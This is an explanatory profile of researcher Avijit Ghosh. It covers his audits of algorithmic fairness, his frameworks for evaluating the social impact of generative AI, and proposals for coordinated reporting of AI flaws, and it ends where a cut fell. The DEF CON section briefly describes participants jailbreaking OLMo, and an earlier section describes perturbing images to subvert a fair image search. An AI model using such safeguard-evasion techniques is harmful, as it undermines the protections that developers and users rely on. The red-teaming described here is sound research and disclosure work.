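# Avijit Ghosh on social-impact evaluation and the case against fully autonomous agents

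## Who is Avijit Ghosh, and what did his fairness research find?

Avijit Ghosh is a computer scientist who studies whether automated systems treat people fairly, and what companies and governments should do about systems that don't. He works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. In June 2026, he described himself on his profile there as Lead Technical AI Policy Researcher.

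Ghosh studied chemical and financial engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, then moved in 2019 to Northeastern University in Boston for a doctorate in computer science under Christo Wilson, who audits online platforms. During the doctorate he interned at Twitter and at Fiddler, a company that sells tools for monitoring machine-learning models. In June 2023 he defended his thesis on algorithmic fairness in the real world. He also worked at AdeptID, which makes job-matching software, before he joined Hugging Face in March 2024 and turned to policy and the evaluation of generative AI. His website also lists a lectureship at Northeastern and a research post at the University of Connecticut.

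Ghosh did most of his fairness research during his doctorate, and much of it concerns how fairness techniques work in practice. Some of it consists of algorithmic audits, which are tests, often by outsiders, of whether a working system treats groups of people differently. Protected attributes define the groups. They are traits, such as gender or race, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is discriminating directly on a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which is applying a rule that looks neutral but produces substantially different outcomes for different groups. Withholding the protected attribute from an algorithm seems an easy way to avoid disparate treatment. In 2019, Facebook gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether it also reduces unequal outcomes.

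### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, the source audience, and returned a much larger set of users who shared "common qualities" with them. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age* explains that a clothing shop may aim its ads at men alone, but US law gives special protection to credit, employment and housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in March 2018. In the settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to build a version of the tool for those three areas, called Special Ad Audiences, that ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests and zip code. Both versions stayed available, so outsiders could compare them.

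Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, compared Facebook's Lookalike and Special Ad audiences between October and December 2019. Ghosh was the second of five authors. The team used New York voter records, which give each voter's gender, to make seven lists of 10,000 people, ranging from 0% to 100% men. They created one Lookalike and one Special Ad audience from each list, ran the same bland advertisement for Google search to both, and used Facebook's own report to see who had been shown it.

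The two tools produced similar results. When the source list contained only women, the Lookalike ad's audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad version's was 91.2%. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. The audiences also reflected the ages in the source lists, although the Special Ad audience built from voters over 65 was up to six years younger on average than its Lookalike counterpart.

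Facebook did not report race, so the team used North Carolina records, in which voters state their race. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters and checked how far each audience overlapped with separate reference lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. Facebook told advertisers roughly how many people a campaign could reach in a day and let them exclude a list. If excluding the white reference list cut an audience's estimated reach from 397,000 to 360,000, then about 37,000 people on that list were in the audience, or 46% of the 81,000 whom Facebook could reach from it. The Special Ad audience grown from Black voters contained 62.3% of the reachable Black reference list and 12.3% of the white one. The Lookalike figures were 61.0% and 16.0%, so removing the demographic inputs had, if anything, slightly widened the gap. Most members of these audiences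 appeared in neither reference list, so the team called the racial result suggestive rather than conclusive. *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, a separate study using data from January 2020 and January 2021, also found, according to MediaWell's summary, that both tools produced lists that leaned towards whichever racial group dominated the advertiser's own.

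The team also simulated an employer seeking people similar to its current staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. The team built a Special Ad audience from those matches and used it to run a generic job ad. The people who were shown the ad were 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook's own workforce was 63% men at the time, so the tool appears to have exaggerated the imbalance. This was one experiment with one employer, and the team did not generalise from it.

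This happens because other data stand in for the missing attribute. Housing segregation makes a zip code informative about race, and among thousands of features an algorithm can infer gender from combinations that no one would recognise as gendered. Sapiezynski and colleagues thought the remedy itself was wrong, and did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. They suggested switching off both tools, along with Facebook's optimisation of ad delivery, for housing, credit and job ads. Switching off the optimisation matters because delivery added a skew of its own. When the team sent different job ads to a single audience built from random users, men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28% of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs.

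Ghosh credits his research and outreach with "causing Facebook to remove their biased ad targeting algorithm" and with helping to shape regulation in New York City. His biography at ITIF, a technology policy think tank, repeats both claims. The audit did recommend removing the algorithm, but it is harder to say how much it contributed compared with years of litigation and other people's studies.

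### The pymetrics audit and the dispute over cooperation

The Facebook team bought ads like any other customer, without asking anyone's permission. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson calls such audits "permissionless" and distinguishes them from audits his group has done with willing companies. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known of these cooperative audits, which concerned pymetrics, a startup that screened job applicants. Ghosh was again second author, in a group of four Northeastern researchers and four pymetrics employees. The employees contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but, according to the auditors, did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

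Applicants played twelve games adapted from psychological experiments. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to separate 50 to 100 of the client's best employees from a sample of other players, then scored applicants by how closely they resembled those employees. Before deployment, it tested the model on another set of players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their gender and ethnicity. It used the four-fifths rule from US federal hiring guidelines, which says the pass rate of the least successful group should be at least 80% of the pass rate of the most successful group. For example, if 50% of white applicants pass, at least 40% of Black applicants should pass.

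In summer 2020 the auditors examined pymetrics' source code and eight of its model-building notebooks, one of them with the full data from a real client. They checked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether models took demographic data as inputs. They also checked whether a client could deliberately get a biased model past the test, whether staff could do so by error or on purpose, and whether the way pymetrics prepared its data distorted the test.

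The code applied the rule correctly, and the models used no demographic inputs. When the auditors fed in manipulated employee data, they never obtained a biased model that the code failed to flag. They did find a real gap in the software, which didn't stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable. A subtler concern was that when a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled in the missing value with the median for all players, although both missing data and style of play differed between demographic groups. Re-running the test with other ways of filling in missing values made little difference, and the model still passed. The auditors could not directly check whether the players in the test set resembled real applicants, so they relied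 on the company's own data.

Pymetrics passed the audit, but the company and the auditors had agreed in advance to limit what it covered. The auditors agreed not to challenge the choice of the four-fifths rule or the demographic categories, and not to test combinations such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. This omission matters because a selection method can pass the four-fifths rule without measuring ability. A lottery passes, for example, because it selects every group at about the same rate.

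The audit's funding was also contentious. pymetrics paid for it, and the auditors knew this would look like a conflict of interest. They took the payment as a grant to the university, received all of it before delivering any findings, and published the contract and budget. They kept the right to publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They also defended being paid, arguing that if only unpaid audits count as objective, few people can afford to do them and graduate students end up working for nothing.

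These safeguards address the suspicion that a company could buy a favourable result, but they do less about the incentives around audits in general. Engler (2021), in *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, looked at the early public audits of hiring systems and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own" without meaningful standards. A company that volunteers for an audit can choose the standard it is judged by, and a company with something to hide can decline to be audited. But no outsider could have read pymetrics' code or tried to get a biased model through it, and Wilson and colleagues presented their work partly as a guide for regulators who might one day make audits compulsory. The Facebook team, by contrast, could choose its questions freely but could not see the system's internal workings.

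### Measuring the worst-off subgroup

Another paper from the same year, *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021), covers the combinations of groups that the pymetrics audit left out. Ghosh wrote it with his co-authors during his internship at Fiddler. Intersectional fairness concerns people who belong to several groups at once, whose disadvantage may not show in any one of them.

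An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a hiring test sorts applicants by gender and by membership of group A or B, with equal numbers in all four subgroups, and they pass at these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Women | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Both genders | 0.45 | 0.45 | |

Women in group A pass half as often as men in group A. But an auditor who compares only men with women, or only group A with group B, would find a pass rate of 0.45 for both and report them as equal. Computer scientists call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

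The proposed remedy is simple. Work out the rate $r_i$ for every subgroup $i$, then divide the lowest by the highest:

$$\text{worst-case ratio} = \frac{\min_i r_i}{\max_i r_i}$$

A ratio of 1 means equality. In this example the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, well below four-fifths. The same ratio can be calculated for error rates or for a group's share of the top places in a ranking, so a company can add it to measurements it already makes.

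Ghosh and colleagues tried the measure on a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. They looked at false negatives, people who passed although the model had predicted failure. The rate was about 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, which suggests that men fared worse. But it was 3.9% for Black women, more than double the 1.5% for white men. Across groups defined by both race and gender, the rate ranged from 0.24% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men. The worst-case ratio, the lowest rate divided by the highest, was therefore under 0.04, compared with 0.36 for gender alone.

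That ratio falls close to zero whenever the lowest rate does, even if the absolute gap is small, and here the gap is about six percentage points. Ghosh and his co-authors noted that combining more attributes leaves fewer people in each subgroup, so the lowest of many small-sample rates may be largely due to chance. They suggested adding tests of statistical significance but did not provide them. The method also cannot account for people who belong partly to two groups, such as multiracial people.

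The paper is also in tension with the pymetrics audit. Wilson and colleagues justified leaving out intersectional groups by saying that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does not treat them as protected. They added that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could invite a lawsuit. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, however, pointed to cases of intersectional discrimination that the commission lists on its website.

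### When the demographic labels are wrong

Every measure so far requires knowing each person's gender and race. Employers and lenders often don't know these, because law or custom discourages them from asking, so some guess. US lenders and health insurers, for instance, have used a tool that infers ethnicity from surname and address.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested how inferred gender and race labels affect a fair ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its recruiter search. The algorithm reorders a list of candidates so that each group's share at the top matches its share of the whole. If a group makes up 30% of candidates, for example, at least three of its members must appear in the first ten places and at least six in the first twenty. The researchers measured the error rates of five inference tools, four that used names and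 one that used faces. They then applied the algorithm to 3,251 chess players ranked by rating, 3,308 US startup founders ranked by funds raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes. They took gender from the data sources. For race, three paid workers labelled each photograph and the researchers used the majority label, which they therefore called "perceived" race. They compared the original ranking, the reordering with these reference labels, and the reordering with inferred labels.

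The algorithm worked with the reference labels, but with inferred labels it came much closer to the original, unfair order in the chess data, and with one pair of tools it did worse than no correction. One tool labelled 15 white and two Asian chess players as Hispanic men. The algorithm therefore counted plenty of Hispanic men near the top and did not promote the actual Hispanic men, who ended up with less representation than they started with. Among the founders, another tool labelled three high-ranking Black men as white or Asian, and the algorithm made up for the apparent shortage by moving two low-ranking Black men to very high places. The equestrian ranking became fairer on average, but it disadvantaged Hispanic men, which the original order had not done. A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed in any of these cases, so an operator who watched only that measure would have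 missed these problems.

The authors advised developers not to use inferred demographics in fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. They doubted that accounting for uncertainty in the algorithm would solve the problem, since the results would be fair only on average over many rankings. That may be enough for a dating site, but someone applying for one job is ranked only once. Mehrotra and Vishnoi pursued the idea anyway, developing a ranking method for cases where each person's group is uncertain but follows a known probability distribution, according to *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023).

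Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) showed in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that an adversary can deliberately cause errors in inference tools, beyond those the tools already make. They built an image search engine with a fairness step that Shopify had used. The step mixes results based on how different the people in them look, and it needs no demographic labels. They then added pictures with changes too small for a person to see. The fairness step treated some light-skinned men as dark-skinned and moved them up the results, with almost no loss of relevance. An attacker could do this without access to the search engine's models, as long as they could get pictures into its index.

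By then computer scientists had proposed classifiers (programs that sort people into categories, such as "admit" or "reject") that tolerate wrong demographic labels or do without them. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers. Two ignored fairness, seven were conventional fair classifiers that treated the labels as correct, three allowed for errors in the labels, and two didn't use them. The data covered public health insurance and employment in California, law school admissions, and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. The researchers flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, trained every classifier on the result, and scored its fairness against the true records, repeating this ten times at each probability. The score averaged two gaps between women and men, one in false positives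 and one in true positives, and zero was ideal. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't prove that both gaps were small.

Fairness methods did better here than in the ranking study. Two conventional classifiers performed well despite the noise, including one that gives more weight in training to combinations of sex and outcome that are underrepresented in the data. Of the three classifiers designed for noisy labels, only one performed consistently well. On three of the four datasets, a method called adversarially reweighted learning was surprisingly about as fair as methods that used sex labels, even though it used none. It trains a second network to find the kinds of cases where the classifier makes the most errors, then gives those cases more weight.

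The studies do not settle why wrong labels badly damaged the rankings but barely affected some classifiers, though two differences in design probably matter. First, LinkedIn's algorithm used each person's label to decide that person's place, while the two robust conventional classifiers used labels only in training, where random errors can partly cancel out. Second, the 2023 experiment introduced errors at random, while the errors in the ranking study came from real tools, which tended to mistake minorities for white people and so hid the groups the algorithm was meant to help. Developers who rely on inferred labels face this second kind of error, so the 2023 result should not reassure them much.

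Even the classifier that did not use anyone's sex failed to solve the shortage of data, because the researchers could confirm it was fair only by checking it against the true records. A company without such records could train the same classifier but could not tell whether it was fair, or whether it stayed fair after the mix of applicants changed.

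## How does he think the social effects of generative AI should be measured?

The systems Ghosh audited as a student each did one task, such as choosing who saw an ad or which applicants to interview, so he and his colleagues could compare how each system treated different groups. A generative model, which produces text, images or sound on request, can do many tasks, from writing a cover letter to answering a medical question. Much of Ghosh's work since 2024 concerns how to measure the social effects of these models, and he has done nearly all of it with others.

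### What can be tested before anyone uses a model

The work builds on *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), a framework led by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Zeerak Talat. The framework drew on a series of expert workshops and a year of literature reviews. Ghosh is one of about thirty authors and contributed to the parts on bias and disparate performance.

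The framework separates what an evaluator can test in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it, from what shows up only among people and society. It has seven categories for the base system:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms, such as a model that pictures every engineer as a man
- cultural values and sensitive content, including hate speech and violence
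- disparate performance, where a model works better for some groups than for others
- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection, including whether a model repeats personal details from its training data
- the financial costs of building and running the system
- data and content moderation labour, meaning the pay and conditions of the people who label data and review disturbing material

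The five societal categories are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Effects in these categories depend on who deploys a model and how. For instance, trustworthiness includes people's tendency to trust a confident wrong answer, which evaluators can observe only by watching people use the system.

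To measure disparate performance, an evaluator gives a model the same tasks in several languages, dialects or accents, marks them all by the same criteria, and reports each group's result separately. The evaluator can then compare the groups using the worst-case ratio from Ghosh's 2021 paper. If a model answers 90% of health questions correctly in English and 60% in Yoruba, the ratio is 60/90, or about 0.67. An average over mostly English questions would hide this gap.

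Evaluators using this measure learn least about some of the groups most likely to get poor service, because languages with little digital text tend to have fewer tests as well as worse models. Scores for small subgroups are also unreliable, as in the 2021 paper. And the evaluator's idea of good performance may not match what Yoruba speakers need from the model.

Even complete and accurate test results would not show how much harm the gap causes, because that depends on whether a clinic offers the model to patients and whether those patients have anyone else to ask. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests when a developer adapts a model for a high-risk use such as healthcare. They recommend the same after a developer adds safety filters, because filters can suppress words that marginalised groups use about themselves. They add that no evaluation can justify an application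 that violates people's rights.

### Who reports what

Such a framework is useful only if someone runs the tests and publishes the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) investigated who does. Ghosh co-led the study with Anka Reuel of Stanford and Jenny Chim of Queen Mary University of London, and the contribution statement lists him at every stage from conception to supervision.

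The team compared first-party evaluation, which is testing that a developer does and reports on its own model, with third-party evaluation by people independent of the developer. They collected 186 sets of documents that developers published when releasing a model, and 183 sources from after release, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the 183, 152 were wholly third-party, 13 wholly first-party, and 18 came from developers who had tested both their own models and other companies'. Annotators scored each source on the seven base-system categories:

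- **0:** no evaluation
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- **2:** a concrete result with little explanation of the method
- **3:** enough detail to understand the evaluation properly

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that let a reader estimate those costs.

First-party reports scored 0.72 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.62. An appendix counts the release reports that scored zero in each category and the third-party evaluations in the dataset, with a paper that tests ten models counted ten times.

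| Category | Release reports scoring zero | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The two averages are not fully comparable. Release reports received a zero for every category they left out, while outside studies were scored only on the categories they had studied. The team also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and such papers are generally more detailed. The release reports' average is roughly 1.7 when only the categories they addressed are counted. Outside studies were still more detailed, but about half of the gap comes from categories that developers left out rather than from thin reporting.

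Outsiders could not fill every gap either. They reported extensively on toxic output, which anyone with access to a model can test, but reported nothing on moderation labour, because only the developer and its contractors have the necessary facts. Their reporting on financial costs scored just 1.0 for each of Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Among well-known developers, Meta and Google had the highest averages, at just under 1.2. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Hugging Face, which employs Ghosh, averaged 0.43 for its own models.

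Reporting has also declined over time. For models released in the third quarter of 2022, the average score was 2.25 for environmental costs and 1.5 for bias. By the second quarter of 2025, they had fallen to 0.27 and 0.32. The earlier quarter had only four models and the later one had 22, so part of the fall may come from different companies releasing models. But individual companies also reported less. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and never more than 1 for the four later releases in the study.

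The decline was uneven. Meta kept scoring 3 on environmental costs for nearly every release, including Llama 4. Four generations of Google's closed Gemini model scored zero in that category at release, while the first three generations of Gemma, whose weights Google publishes, scored 2, 2 and 1. Bias reporting recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, though that figure is based on 11 models. The evidence of a lasting decline is therefore stronger for reporting on environmental costs, which fell again that quarter, to 0.18.

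To find out why, the team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said evaluations happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". An academic said companies pay attention to toxic content because they understand how an offensive output damages their reputation, whereas unequal performance is less obvious to them.

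Some interviewees blamed practical obstacles rather than incentives. They said that they lacked the staff, or that most of the categories had no good tests and designing them would take a long time. A developer at a non-profit that rents its computing power said some providers would not reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes it hard to work out the emissions. The interviewees were the researchers' contacts or people those contacts knew, so their answers suggest explanations but don't show how common each one is.

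Reuel and colleagues measured only what developers publish. A company that runs fifty bias tests and keeps the results private scores 0, while a company that carefully documents one weak test scores 3. A detailed account of a badly biased model also earns a 3, because the score doesn't depend on how good the results are. The fall in bias scores could therefore mean that developers test less, or that they test as much and publish less, but it doesn't show that models have become more biased. Some developers also published results six to eighteen months after release, too late for many people choosing a model.

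The scores look reasonably dependable, since two annotators who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them. The gap between testing and reporting matters less where outsiders have no other source of information. If a developer doesn't say how it treats its moderators, the public can't tell whether it has checked, and an unpublished check doesn't help a regulator or customer compare companies.

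### A common format for results

Reuel and colleagues called for shared infrastructure to collect and compare evaluations, and many of them were already working on it through the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that studies the quality of AI evaluations. The coalition's current work grew out of a workshop on 15 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers wanted to bring together people who study evaluation and people who build models, because no standard existed for assessing broader impacts (EvalEval Coalition, *Evaluating Evaluations*, 2024). Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI host the coalition, which now describes itself as a community of more than 500 people.

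Its first large tool, Every Eval Ever, addresses a problem that affects tests of every kind, which is that a score alone doesn't show how the test was run. For example, different evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. They had used different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks its answers.

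*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard record for evaluation results and a public repository to hold them. Ghosh is the second-last of its 48 authors. Contributors can submit results from leaderboards, papers or evaluation harness logs, and converters automatically translate the output of three popular harnesses. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. It can also link to the individual questions and answers. Software checks that each record is complete and correctly formatted. When two results conflict, the repository keeps both, with the details that might explain the difference.

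By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, or standard tests. Records often left out how a model had been run. Averaged across the formats, only 23% gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% named the service that had run the model. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, excluding human baselines.

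The individual answers can reveal mistakes in an evaluation that don't show in the overall score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a well-known evaluation project, and compared their results with HELM's published ones. On one reasoning test, the published zeros for a model called Pythia came from blank answers. In the rerun, Pythia did answer and earned low scores above zero. On another test, the two runs had drawn different questions from the same dataset despite following the same procedure, so the results weren't comparable.

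A policymaker is unlikely to read files of this kind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), on which Ghosh is again a joint lead author, presents a website that interprets them. The site combines the test results from Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model compiles from papers and code repositories, and basic facts about each model. To decide what a good report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

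For each result, the website shows four things:

- whether the record includes the settings someone would need to rerun the test
- how much of the benchmark's documentation is available
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks come with the benchmark
- whether scores from different reporters or setups are far enough apart to make comparison doubtful

The website lists missing fields by name for researchers and describes them in plain sentences for other readers, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." If someone says that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a reader can also use the website to trace the number to a particular version of the test, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule.

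The team applied this to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings on average and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second result to check a score against. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little.

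The median benchmark had three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). The team takes this as evidence that evaluators document benchmarks poorly, but it may partly reflect gaps in the team's own collection. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the automated system that supplies many of the fields. For the other 424, the documentation might exist in a paper that the system had not processed. The finding that developers supplied no settings has a similar weakness, because a company could have published them somewhere the repository doesn't cover.

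### Can better reporting fix a bad test?

A thorough report can describe a test that measures the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, because concepts such as bias or harm need careful definition before anyone can score them. For example, an evaluator could publish every prompt, setting and answer from a test that counts how often a model writes "she" after "the nurse said", and still learn little about whether the model ranks women's job applications fairly.

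The coalition largely concedes this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues list "adequacy not rigor" as the main limit of their completeness score, and they decline to give grades or pass marks. They reply that readers cannot judge a test's validity without knowing what it was meant to measure, how its designers scored it and where they thought it would fail. The cards display these details when someone has filled them in. Researchers who have the individual answers can also check the test itself, as the blank Pythia responses show.

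This is a good reason to want better records, but a hurried reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A poor test with full documentation will get a higher completeness score than a good test with little documentation, and a reader has to know the subject well enough to notice that the test is poor. The coalition has so far published encouraging comments from interviewees, but no systematic study of whether the cards help people make better decisions.

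Both tools are built around a model's benchmark score, which suits some social effects, such as toxic language and unequal accuracy, better than others. Moderators' wages and a data centre's electricity use don't naturally fit that format, and they are among the hardest facts for outsiders to obtain. The tools can show that a developer has left a field blank, but they give it no new reason to fill it in. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may go on omitting important details, and the interviews suggest that many will unless customers or regulators insist.

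## Who should find and report AI flaws, and who should make the rules?

Better evaluation records depend on developers, who have been publishing less about their models' social effects. Ghosh has also worked on a source of information that companies control less, outsiders who notice flaws in a model and want them fixed.

Software security has had a system for reporting holes, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for about thirty years. A researcher who finds a security hole tells the company privately, gives it time, often 90 days, to fix the hole, and then publishes. MITRE, a US non-profit, manages a public catalogue of known holes, each with a number, so that users can check whether a hole affects them. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a similar system for AI. Ghosh and Sven Cattell, of the hacker community AI Village, contributed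 equally to the paper.

### Why security's system fits AI badly

MITRE's catalogue covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many AI failures don't involve such a weakness. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, though nobody had attacked the system. A model can also mark down women's job applications without breaking a security rule.

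AI failures are also harder to prove. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so one missed email is almost no evidence of a flaw, but a method that gets any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once, but for most others a reporter has to show, using a fair sample, that the model fails more often than it should. Someone who tests a thousand prompts and submits only the twenty worst answers can make a good model look terrible. A company can also act in bad faith and dismiss a valid report as a biased sample when only the company has the data to check. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model without telling anyone, and the reporter may then be unable to reproduce the failure.

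### One report, step by step

Cattell and colleagues propose judging each model against its own documentation. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it works. The intent describes what the system should do, preferably with measurable targets. The scope covers the system's limits, including known problems that the developer does not plan to fix soon.

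Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. According to its model card, it recommends equally qualified men and women at rates no more than three percentage points apart and works only in English. A recruiter notices that it did not recommend a strong candidate who took two years off to care for a child.

That could be an ordinary mistake, so she writes 400 applications that include a career break and submits each one twice, under a man's name and under a woman's. The assistant recommends 62% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 12 points. Treating the two sets as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is

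$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{400}+\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{400}}\approx 0.07,$$

or seven points. The true gap for applications like these is probably between 5 and 19 points, more than the card allows.

In her report, she includes the applications and the assistant's answers, describes the failure as systematic, and names the promise in the model card that the failure contradicts. Software reruns the applications to check that the problem exists. The company then decides whether her examples support her claim, and whether the claim falls within the card's intent and scope. It can accept the report, ask for more data or reject it.

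The company rejects her report. It says the gap was one point among 50,000 real applicants, so her sample must be unrepresentative. In the security system, her only remaining option would be to go public. Cattell and colleagues would let her appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential data without showing it to her. The panel finds an 11-point gap among the real applicants who had taken career breaks, a group too small to move the overall figure. It must still decide whether the three-point promise covers such subgroups, because the card doesn't specify this. If the panel rules that it does, the company starts work on a fix and the flaw goes into a public catalogue. Her applications become a permanent test for later versions, because retraining can bring back an old problem.

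If the company had promised nothing about men and women in its card, the recruiter would have had nothing to report against. Cattell and colleagues saw this problem in the sparse card that the French company Mistral wrote for a base model, which other developers were meant to adapt. They proposed a "common use" clause, under which a purpose comes into scope once enough people use the model for it, whatever the card says. But they did not set the threshold, and they left it to companies to put the process into practice, so a company that dislikes the panel can decline to have one.

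### The trial at DEF CON

McGregor and colleagues, with Ghosh ninth of thirteen authors, describe how the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out the process in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately gave OLMo an over-ambitious model card and offered $10,000 in prizes.

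Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400. McGregor and colleagues say that the judges sent most of the reports back at the first stage of review, but not how many they accepted. The number can't be calculated from the prize money because awards ranged from $50 to $1,000. One security engineer won $2,350, almost a third of the total.

Most participants did what hackers usually do and looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The judges most often rejected reports because they showed one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a systematic one. To keep people engaged, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. The rejections and then the rule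 change frustrated the security engineer, but he went on to document systematic failures and win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus.

The organisers had planned the event in three months and joined together four pieces of software. None of them let participants label the model's answers, for example as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues considered the most useful feature to add. The judges also discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. It passed flagged requests to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo might not follow, instead of blocking them. Participants didn't know this, so some of their reports concerned the way the organisers had connected the two models. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose, local law or chemistry, so the judges had to consult specialists.

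In one report, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that its model card implied it could be used for this. The organisers improved the card by ruling out legal advice. The change warns responsible users, but it did not make OLMo any better at law. If a flaw is defined as a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its documentation, a developer can remove it by changing only the documentation.

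The trial was a weak test of independent adjudication because most of the judges came from the Allen Institute, which made the model, and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the arrangement still fell short of the outside panel in the original proposal.

### Three proposals for outside testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors, including Ghosh, from 24 organisations, was a broader attempt to build such a system. Longpre and Appel summarise its three proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

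First, testers should use a standard report form. It would record the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the form should also record how often the bad answer appears.

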